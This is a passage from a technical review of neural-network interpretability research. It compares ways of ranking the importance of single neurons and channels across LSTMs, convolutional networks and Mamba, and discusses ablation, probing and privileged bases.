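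This visual evidence suggests that a cell encodes whether the text is inside a quotation, but without ablation it cannot show that the network uses the cell to close the quotation. Sajjad and colleagues add that visual inspection is subjective, is too laborious for a whole network, and misses concepts that a group of neurons represents together.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network read one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned only to predict the next byte. They then ran it on labelled reviews, recorded the final cell state, and trained a linear classifier with an L1 penalty on those states to tell positive reviews from negative. One unit had an unusually large weight in the classifier.

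On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two clearly separated peaks, one for each sentiment. Applying a threshold to these values classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units got 92.88 percent. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews, which came out positive or negative respectively. The negative ones sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. This is direct evidence that the unit can influence the output, although they showed only samples and gave no success rate.

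Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, disputed the importance of the sentiment unit. They trained classifiers on the same network's activations, using all units, all units except the sentiment unit, or the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units available | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
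|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| All but the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. On the Stanford data, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment unit alone.

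The other units therefore contain plenty of information about sentiment. The small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 percent is consistent with this, because units that repeat the same information would hardly improve a classifier. It is still remarkable that one unit does nearly as well as 100 random ones. The deletion result does not show whether the network uses the unit when it generates text, because Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit from the classifier's input and left the network intact.

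Their second finding is that accuracy can depend on where the activations are read. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford data reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all units from 91.8 to 52.2 percent. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text still got 89.1 percent. The final state of an LSTM can depend heavily on the last few words, so a ranking based on it may favour neurons that respond to the ending.

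### Grammatical number over a distance

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, provide the strongest case that single neurons in a recurrent network can be important to a task. They studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, and tested it on subject–verb agreement. After "the boys near the car", the network should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", even though the nearest noun is singular.

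Researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured accuracy on sets of 600 sentences with the same structure. Only two units consistently brought accuracy on the hard sentences down to around chance (50 percent). One mattered only for singular subjects and the other only for plural subjects.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without the singular unit | Without the plural unit |
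|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |
| Sentences from a natural corpus | 93.9% | – | 75.3% |

The singular unit shows no large effect on the natural sentences, which mix many structures, so a researcher who used only this test set would have missed the unit.

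Lakretz and colleagues also worked out how the two units store grammatical number. When the subject appears, the unit's input gate opens and writes the number into the cell. The input gate then closes so that a later noun such as "car" cannot overwrite the number, while the forget gate stays near 1 and preserves it. The output gate releases the number before the verb. The unit's outgoing weights to singular verbs differ clearly from those to plural verbs, so it raises the probability of the correct form.

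A third unit helps control the gates of the two number units. Researchers found it by training a linear probe to predict how deeply each word is nested in its sentence's structure, then examining the units with unusually large weights. One of them stayed active from the subject to the main verb, even when another verb came in between, and its activity dropped immediately afterwards. It has exceptionally strong connections to the number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their contents and ignore new nouns.

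The same network also encodes number in a more distributed way. When the verb closely follows the subject, ablating either number unit does little harm, because at least ten other units encode the number of the most recent noun. Ablating those ten together reduced accuracy on these sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. The ten units switch to the new value as soon as another noun appears, so after "the boys near the car" they encode the number of "car" rather than "boys".

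A single network could have developed this arrangement by accident, so Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the experiment on 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They ranked each network's units by how much damage removing each one caused, then removed the top units together. Average accuracy for plural subjects followed by a singular noun fell to chance after they removed two units, less than 0.2 percent of the network. Accuracy on gender agreement fell close to chance after they removed three. In 19 of the 20 networks, the top unit showed the same pattern of storing and protecting grammatical number. Some networks represented singular and plural as negative and positive values of one unit, while others used a separate unit for one of the values.

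This account also predicts that, with so few units carrying number over a distance, the network should fail when it has to track the number of two subjects at once, as in "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". Lakretz and colleagues found that the LSTM did fail on the inner verb ("watches"), with accuracy below chance in the difficult cases. Italian speakers also made more errors on that verb but stayed above chance. Because the prediction was about new sentences, its success is better evidence for the account than the original ablations alone.

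Ablation results can also depend on which words the researcher tests. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) identified ten "integrator" units among the 650 in an LSTM layer. These units were expected to matter when a prediction depends on distant words. Ablating them did less damage than ablating ten random units when averaged over all words, but more damage at the last word of each sentence.

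### Agreement between separately trained networks

Ablating single units requires a task with right and wrong answers, and probing requires labels. Dalvi et al. and Bau et al. found a way to rank neurons without either. They assumed that if several networks learn the same task separately, the most important neurons in each will have counterparts in the others.

The method runs all the networks on the same text and records one activation per word for each neuron. The score of neuron i in network m is its highest correlation with any neuron j in any other network m′:

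score(i, m) = max |ρ(xᵢ in network m, xⱼ in network m′)|

where ρ is the Pearson correlation and x is the list of a neuron's activations. The formula that Dalvi and colleagues give omits the absolute value, which can matter. In an English–Arabic network, Bau and colleagues found a neuron with high activation for present-tense verbs and low activation for past-tense ones. Its correlation with the closest neuron in a second English–Arabic network was 0.66, and with the closest one in an English–French network it was −0.69. Which tense gets the positive sign is arbitrary, so a strong negative correlation is just as good a match.

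When Dalvi and colleagues zeroed the top 50 neurons in this label-free ranking, 2.5 percent of the total, BLEU fell by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Bau and colleagues ranked only the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer, where 50 neurons are 10 percent. Zeroing the top 50 again lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, but zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3.

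To check whether the method simply picks neurons with unusually large or variable activations, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons of a single network by variance or by distance from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10 percent of their top 50 neurons with the cross-network ranking, and ablating their top neurons did less damage than ablating the top neurons of the cross-network ranking.

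Many of the top neurons encode the position of a word in the sentence. In one English–Spanish network, position accounts for 92 percent of the variance of the top-ranked neuron. The third-ranked neuron mostly encodes the identity of the current word. Every network can easily represent position in a single neuron, so the method probably favours simple properties like this one. A neuron can be important and still score low if the other networks spread the same information over several neurons.

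Bau and colleagues tried to allow for this with two other scores. One measures how well all the neurons of another network predict a given neuron, and it gave similar ablation results. The other, SVCCA, finds directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that two networks share. Erasing five of these directions lowered BLEU by 15 points, about as much as zeroing 50 neurons. Even in an LSTM, then, directions located what translation depended on more compactly than single neurons did.

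Removing neurons in the order ranked by Linguistic Correlation Analysis hurt translation less than removing them in the cross-network order. The ranking for semantic tags, which label aspects of a word's meaning, did slightly more damage than the one for parts of speech. Both probably did less damage than the cross-network ranking because translation also depends on other information, such as position in the sentence, and a probe trained on these labels cannot identify neurons that encode only position.

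### Changing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues then tried to control translations by changing a few activations. They looked for neurons in the English encoder that predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. For each word they wanted to change, they replaced the activations of the most predictive neurons before the network produced its translation. They chose each new value from the line through the neuron's average activations for the current and the desired property, trying several distances along it. They counted a change as successful when the corresponding word in the translation had the desired property.

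| Change, English to Spanish | Neurons changed | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Changing tense lowered BLEU by about 2 points at the best setting. Most failures still removed the old tense. In attempts to change the present to the past, only 8 percent of the words stayed in the present, while 42 percent ended up with no tense. The neuron is clearly involved in tense, but changing it removes the original tense more reliably than it produces the new one.

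The success rates also somewhat overstate how well the changes worked, because a translation can have the intended property but still have the wrong meaning. Strong changes to a number neuron turned "The interested parties" into "Gran útil", which is singular but means roughly "great useful".

Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to control because more neurons share them. Gender may also be harder to control because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the network usually has to find a synonym to change it, as when it replaced the feminine "partes" with the masculine "partidos". If no good synonym exists, the network may fail even if few neurons encode gender.

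The difference between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between the low success rate for number and the two number units in the LSTM language model. The language model has to keep the subject's number in its own state until it reaches the verb. The translation networks use attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoder's state for every source word, so they have less need for a single unit that preserves the number. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it.

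### Why single units may stand out in LSTMs

Radford and colleagues conjectured that gates encourage the network to align concepts with single units, because each gate multiplies only one unit. This is the best argument from architecture for such alignment. Suppose a two-unit memory has to keep whether the subject is singular or plural and erase the previous word. If each item has its own unit, one forget gate can stay at 1 while the other goes to 0. But if both items are spread over both units, no setting of the two gates keeps one item and erases the other.

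The need to retain some information for a long time strengthens this argument. A cell with a forget gate of 0.99 retains 10 percent of its original value after 230 characters, while one with a gate of 0.999 retains 79 percent. Long-term storage therefore requires a forget gate very close to 1, which is unsuitable for information that should change with every word. A network can meet both requirements by storing the two kinds of information in separate units.

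*Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum* (2018) provides independent evidence that the memory cell matters. It reports results for LSTMs trained with different parts removed. On a translation task, removing the gated memory cell lowered BLEU from 38.2 to 26.5, while removing the simpler recurrent network inside the LSTM lowered it only to 37.8. These results do not support the further claim that gated memory puts each concept in its own unit.

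The architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because the same LSTM stored grammatical number in two units over long distances and in at least ten over short ones. All these units have the same kind of gates, but information held over long distances needs more protection from later nouns. Similarly, the translation LSTMs of Dalvi and colleagues used several dozen neurons for nouns and verbs, which are often identifiable from the word itself.

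Small width is a weaker explanation for the specialised units than gates are. It certainly made these units easier to find, since testing 1,300 units one by one takes little compute. But under the superposition hypothesis, a narrower network should have to pack more features into each neuron, which would make the neurons less specialised. The choice of concepts probably also contributed, because researchers looked for properties that a network must remember over a distance, such as quotation marks and grammatical number. None of these studies compared otherwise identical networks with and without gates on single units, so the link between gates and specialised units remains a conjecture.

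### Mamba and other state-space models

Recurrent networks have returned as state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known. Like an LSTM, Mamba processes text in order and carries a state of fixed size. Its update is linear in the previous state, so training can process many positions in parallel. Each coordinate of the state decays at its own rate, and the input determines how much of the old value to keep, much as a forget gate does. If the argument about gates is right, individual state coordinates in Mamba should be worth ranking too.

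Most work on Mamba, however, has studied larger components. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) replaced the activations of whole components and found that, as in transformers, replacing those in the middle layers at the last word of the subject strongly affected factual answers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested methods from transformers, including steering with directions in the activations, on Mamba and RWKV, another modern recurrent network. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measured influence by layer and found it concentrated in the middle and late layers.

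Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, come closer to ranking single units. They argue that state-space models lack the explicit neurons of transformers, and analyse 768 "activation subspaces" in one layer of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Each "subspace" appears to be a single coordinate of a weighted sum of the layer's states over the text. They zeroed the 668 whose values varied most across inputs, one at a time, and 435 of these changes reduced next-word accuracy by at least 2 percent.

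If this result holds, Mamba looks very different from the LSTM in which two of 1,300 units stood out. But the tests also differ, because accuracy on general text depends on many abilities, while agreement tests only one. Some of the damage could also come from setting activations to zero, so the test is worth repeating with mean ablation.

Mohan and colleagues also ablated units related to facts in Mamba and GPT-2 Small, and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts worse. In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact, by 46 percent for continents and 475 percent for capitals. In GPT-2, it fell for seven of the nine. The researchers interpret this contrast as a sign that Mamba stores facts in relatively few overlapping subspaces. An equally good explanation is that the method chose the wrong neurons in GPT-2, since removing neurons that store a fact should not improve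 the model's prediction of that fact.

Their third result is that multiplying the selected activations by 2 or 5 improves Mamba on six benchmarks. The reported figures are hard to reconcile, because the average improvement (23.3 percent) is larger than the maximum (17.5 percent). In a separate comparison on one of these benchmarks, the intervention left accuracy unchanged at 72.5 percent, while the same change to random subspaces lowered it to 67 percent. This suggests that the selected units tolerate amplification better than random ones, but it doesn't show that they limit the model's performance.

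*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) examines individual neurons, but in a simplified model with 50 hidden neurons and artificial data. During training, the neurons' weights aligned with the features that determined the correct class and hardly changed in the direction of irrelevant features. The neurons studied were those that read Mamba's output, not the coordinates of its memory.

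Zeroing Mamba's state coordinates on sentences such as "the boys near the car greet" would match the LSTM experiments more closely. The 130-million-parameter model has about 590,000 state coordinates, compared with 1,300 units in the LSTM, so it would make sense to shortlist coordinates with gradients before ablating them one by one.

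## What was found in convolutional networks

A neuron here means a whole channel. Much of the early evidence that single neurons have recognisable meanings came from image networks, as did the main evidence that such neurons may hardly matter.

### Concepts in single channels

For *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden. Its labels range from 11 colours and 47 textures to 584 kinds of object. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has an average of 59,250 images per colour but only 38 per type of scene.

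Raising or lowering the IoU cut-off of 0.04 changes how many channels count as detectors, but not which networks have more of them. The activation threshold, which keeps the top 0.5 percent of a channel's values, has more influence on the labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, describes one channel that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown".

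To check the labels, the researchers showed people the image patches that most activated each channel of AlexNet, an early classifier with five convolutional layers, trained here to recognise scenes. A channel counts as interpretable in the table if raters accepted a description that another person had written for it. The raters then judged the automatic labels of these channels. The last column multiplies the share of channels that were interpretable by the share of those channels whose automatic labels were accepted.

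| Layer | Interpretable channels | Most common type | Automatic label accepted | Accepted, as a share of all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | Colour | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | Texture | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | Object | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | Object | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | Object | 71% | 54% |

The method is therefore most reliable in the last layer. The first layer's figure is low partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. People could describe many channels in that layer that the method labelled badly.

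ResNet's last convolutional layer had detectors for the most concepts, followed by those of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours layers with many channels, and VGG had the most concepts relative to its size. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains several objects. Networks trained without human labels, for example by putting video frames in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

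### The rotation test

These matches would mean little if arbitrary mixtures of channels matched concepts just as well. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new value was a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotated layer had detectors for 80 percent fewer concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

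Accuracy is the same by construction with or without the rotation, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also ran a test in which accuracy could have differed. They froze the lower layers, reset the top layers and retrained them on either rotated or unrotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it, so the top layers could learn almost equally well from either version.

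The 80 percent drop is good evidence that a channel is a more meaningful unit than a random mixture of channels. It justifies searching for concepts one channel at a time and fits the argument that channels have a privileged basis. But a random mixture is a weak baseline, and a carefully chosen direction could still match a concept better than any channel does. The test also cannot show whether the network uses its concept detectors, because IoU measures only what a channel encodes.

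High accuracy does not guarantee interpretable channels. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each channel during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 percent but considerably reduced its number of detectors. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its channels as it learns.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

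Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They measured

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. For channels, they averaged over positions first. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1.

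They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images increased. In a multilayer perceptron that recognises handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and this increase was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, selective channels were no more important than others.

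Channels were set to zero because replacing them with their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks, which makes sense for ReLU channels that are often zero anyway.

Morcos and colleagues also studied memorisation. They shuffled some of the training labels, so that networks could learn those labels only by memorising them, then removed units from the trained networks in random order. Networks that had memorised more labels generally lost training accuracy sooner. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that were most accurate on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that were least accurate. Morcos and colleagues suggested that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be in use.

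They describe this as greater reliance on "single directions", meaning single units or weighted combinations of units. The phrase can mislead someone who wants to rank units, because the experiment measures how quickly accuracy falls as more random units are removed. That indicates how much damage a network can tolerate, but not which units are most important.

### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a selective channel. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but recorded accuracy for each class separately. One channel in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of scene from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on bedrooms fell by 15 points and on youth hostels by 23. Removing a channel that responds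 to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any one of more than half of the channels in that layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while overall accuracy always fell by less than 1 point.

The difference arises because overall accuracy averages over all the classes. With 365 equally common classes, losing 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Suppose a network has 100 equally common classes, and that removing channel A costs one class 20 points and the others nothing, while removing channel B costs every class 1 point. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points without A and by 1 point without B, so the unselective B ranks first by overall accuracy, even though A ranks first by a wide margin for the one class that depends on it.

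Both groups can therefore be right, and Zhou and colleagues found both patterns in the same network. Removing a more selective channel tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-affected class. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found some units that mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none.

Looking only at the worst-affected class can mislead, because one of 365 classes may lose several points by chance. The study's best safeguard is a rotation control, in which the researchers ablated random directions in the layer. Chance could affect the result just as much there, but the worst-affected class lost less than when they ablated real channels. They also used the concepts that a channel matched to predict which class its removal would hurt most. In networks not used to build the predictor, it was right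 for 39 percent of channels, compared with about 0.3 percent for a random guess.

Individual classes also depend on small groups of channels. Removing the five channels most important to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels had almost no effect.

Batch normalisation may account for part of the disagreement. It reduced the damage to single classes in AlexNet, and Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks by default. But the choice of measure matters more. Someone ranking channels for bedrooms should measure accuracy on bedrooms, just as the importance of the LSTM's singular unit was visible only on sentences that required it.

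### Changing selectivity during training

Ablating a unit reveals how a network copes without something it has learned to use. It cannot reveal whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = usual classification loss − α × average selectivity

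A negative α discourages selective channels and a positive α encourages them. In ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 percent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, the network was about as accurate as one trained normally. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25 percent at an α of 5. In another network, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2 points.

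A network might satisfy the penalty and stay as selective for classes by rotating its class information into mixtures of channels. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of channels with the highest selectivity. On average across layers, this maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty did more than rotate the information. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so these layers still had directions that were selective for a class even though their single channels had become less selective.

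This is strong evidence that an image classifier can work well without class-selective channels, but much weaker evidence that a normally trained network doesn't depend on the ones it has. The bedroom and waterfall results suggest that it may.

Class selectivity is also a poor measure of whether a channel has a clear meaning. A perfect bed detector is active for bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so it is not fully selective for any of these classes. Reducing class selectivity might therefore leave many concept detectors intact. An experiment that penalised matches with Broden's concepts would be more relevant to the results of *Network Dissection*.

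### PCACE and the positions in a channel's map

Both selectivity scores average each channel's map into one number, which discards where the channel was active. Suppose a class score is high when a channel is active on the left of an image and low when the channel is equally active on the right. The channel's mean and maximum are the same in both cases, so neither correlates with the class score, although the channel's activations on the left predict the score perfectly.

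Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman (2021), in *PCACE*, designed a ranking that keeps this information. For each channel, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on several hundred images, usually of one class. Record the channel's whole map and the class score before softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities between 0 and 1.
2. Treat every position as a separate variable, which gives 676 variables for a map of 26 by 26. Combine them into fewer variables by principal component analysis, which preserves as much of their variation as possible.
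3. Fit a curve to each of these variables and to the class score, choosing the curves that make the correlation between the transformed score and the sum of the transformed variables as high as possible.
4. Rank the channels by the absolute value of this correlation.

The curves let the method detect nonlinear relationships, but they also make it easier to find a high correlation by chance, especially with only 300 images per class, as in the ImageNet experiments. Repeating the ranking with shuffled class scores would show how much of a channel's correlation is due to this flexibility. Keeping the positions separate also has a drawback. If a cat can appear anywhere in the picture, a cat detector will be active at different positions in different images, and its average or maximum across positions may be a more useful summary.

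Many top-ranked channels responded to edges or to things near the object rather than the object itself. In the first layer of ResNet-18, the channel ranked second for Egyptian cats was most active beside the cat, while a channel that focused on the cat came last. The choice of images may explain this. If every picture shows a cat and a channel responds equally to all of them, its activity cannot correlate with differences in the cat score, even if that channel is necessary for distinguishing cats from dogs. Using images from several classes would reduce this problem.

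Casacuberta and colleagues also applied PCACE to a network that estimates air pollution from photographs of London streets. The second-ranked channel responded to trees. They regard this as a sign that the ranking works, since trees plausibly predict pollution. This is weak evidence without an ablation. A tree channel can correlate with the pollution estimate because trees are rarer on busy roads, even if the network bases its estimate on the roads.

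*Neuron ranking* (Adamczewski and Park, 2019) instead scores channels by their contribution to the output. The method multiplies each channel by an "importance switch" and trains the switches to give correct predictions while the network's weights stay fixed. The switches in a layer sum to 1, so one can increase only if others decrease. The ranking was similar to one based on Shapley values. This agreement is more informative than agreement between two correlation scores, because both methods measure how changing the channels affects the network's performance.

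### The retrained InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, became the standard network for studying single channels. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts its early neurons into families, such as a dozen neurons that detect the same feature in different orientations. The last layer was much harder to interpret. One well-known neuron elsewhere in the network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took such neurons as evidence of superposition.

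In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the retrained network. According to Cammarata, flaws in the architecture had overloaded the late layers, and weak interpretability tools made the problem look worse.

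The best argument against superposition comes from varying the network's size. Superposition should produce more mixed neurons in smaller networks, but Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly interpretable. A neuron in a small version might respond to cars in general, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

*Network Dissection* partly supports the claim about architecture, since the more recent ResNet and DenseNet had detectors for more concepts than GoogLeNet. But it also found that batch normalisation, one of the most common improvements, made channels less interpretable. The effect of architecture on interpretability may therefore depend a great deal on which changes are made.

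The 99 percent figure is also not comparable with *Network Dissection*'s results. "Easily interpretable" is a judgement about whether a neuron's behaviour makes sense, while *Network Dissection* requires a measured overlap with a concept from a fixed list. A judgement can recognise concepts that the list lacks, but it leaves more room for generous descriptions. For example, Cammarata now attributes the neuron's response to cats and cars to a V shape that they share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Checking whether the neuron responds to similar V shapes in pictures of other things would test this explanation.

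Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and extends it to language models. Chris Potts of Stanford University, a sceptic quoted in the news report, considers it little more than a hunch. That seems too harsh for the image results, where changing the architecture had a large and specific effect. Still, a neuron that is easy to describe may be unimportant, and ablating the retrained neurons class by class would help show which ones the network depends on.

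*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives evidence that single neurons do not reveal every feature in the network's early layers. It used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron and that filled gaps among the known ones. They also split some polysemantic neurons into features with clearer meanings. Both findings are compatible with most neurons being interpretable, because a layer can have readable neurons and still represent other features only in combinations of neurons. A ranking of single channels would miss those other features.

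## What the methods assume about the architecture, and the case of fully connected networks

Ranking neurons makes sense only if single neurons are better units than mixtures of them. In a network without nonlinear functions they are not. Suppose a network computes y = W₂W₁x, with hidden activations h = W₁x. For any rotation matrix R,

W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x

The network on the right gives the same output as the original network for every input, but each of its hidden activations is a mixture of the original network's.

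Suppose there are two hidden neurons and the output is simply the first, y = h₁. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the hidden activations are

h₁′ = 0.71h₁ − 0.71h₂ and h₂′ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

and the output is y = 0.71h₁′ + 0.71h₂′. One relevant neuron with a weight of 1 has become two with a weight of 0.71 each. On an input with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, ablating the first neuron of the original network lowers the output from 1 to 0, and ablating the second has no effect. In the rotated network, ablating either neuron lowers the output to 0.5. A rotation by 60 degrees would even put the second neuron first, with effects of 0.25 and 0.75.

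All these networks have the same loss, so the task does not determine which one training produces, and any ranking of the coordinates is arbitrary. Measurements of the whole layer are still meaningful. An unpenalised linear probe on all the activations is just as accurate after the rotation, and the sum of gradient times activation over the layer is unchanged.

### What an activation function changes

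An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. For example, suppose two ReLU neurons have totals before the ReLU of (−1, 1) on one input and (−1, −1) on another. The ReLU turns these into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so later layers can distinguish the inputs. Rotating the totals by 45 degrees first gives (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41). The ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so later layers cannot distinguish the inputs, whatever their weights.

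Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes made before an activation function can be reversed after it. Any invertible change can be reversed if there is no activation function. With a sigmoid, which squeezes each neuron's input into the range 0 to 1, only a reordering of the neurons can be reversed. With ReLU, multiplying each neuron by a positive number can also be reversed. They proved that these ReLU changes map the neurons' own axes onto each other, and that no finite set of other directions has this property.

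Experiments by Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, agree with the algebra. They started from a small convolutional network with 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated one layer's totals before the ReLU, froze that layer, retrained the later ones, and repeated this layer by layer. Accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had kept random, untrained weights. Retraining did make up for a rotation in the AlexNet experiment, but that rotation came after the activation function, where the next layer's weights can reverse it.

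Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether the activation function explains why single channels match human concepts better than mixtures do. Rotating the channels reduced the share that matched a concept in an ordinary ResNet-50, but not in a version without the activation function at the end of each residual block. This result strongly supports the explanation and affects which channels are worth ranking. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, also lacks an activation function at that point, and its channels there matched concepts no better than rotated ones.

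A privileged basis can differ between networks. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of separately trained ResNet-20s one to one and measured the correlation within each pair. Making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly changed the correlations, and all but the narrowest trained networks matched each other less well than untrained ones did. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that the axes of separately trained image networks align better than chance, because rotating one network's axes lowered the similarity. These findings are compatible, since the first compares trained networks with untrained ones and the second compares original axes with rotated ones. A ranking of neurons therefore applies to only one trained network, and has to be redone if the same architecture is retrained.

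### Scale, sign and the scores they affect

For any positive number c, ReLU(cu) = c × ReLU(u). Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron's activation and its raw difference of means both grow tenfold, while its weight in an unpenalised probe falls to a tenth of its previous value. The effect of ablating the neuron doesn't change. Gradient times activation also stays the same, because the gradient shrinks by a factor of 10.

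Gated neurons have even more freedom. Such a neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

SiLU(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves this vector unchanged. The activation, which is the product of the first two factors, changes sign. Multiplying w_in by any other nonzero number and dividing w_out by the same number also leaves the vector unchanged. The gate's weights can't be rescaled in this way, because SiLU(cu) does not equal c × SiLU(u).

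The choice of sign can greatly change a score. Suppose a gated neuron has activations of −3 and −2 on two inputs with the concept, and 1 and 2 on two inputs without it. Its average precision is (1/3 + 2/4)/2, or about 0.42. In the equivalent network with the signs reversed, its average precision is 1.

The table lists the scores that stay the same under each change.

| Score | Changing the scale | Reversing the sign |
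|---|---|---|
| Raw difference of means, absolute value | Changes | Same |
| Standardised difference or correlation, absolute value | Same | Same |
| Average precision, or IoU with a percentile threshold | Same | Changes |
| Class selectivity | Same | Changes |
| Absolute probe weight, raw activations | Changes | Same |
| Absolute probe weight, standardised activations | Same | Same |
| Size of the gradient or of the output weights alone | Changes | Same |
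| Gradient times activation, integrated gradients, conductance, attribution patching | Same | Same |
| Effect of zero or mean ablation | Same | Same |

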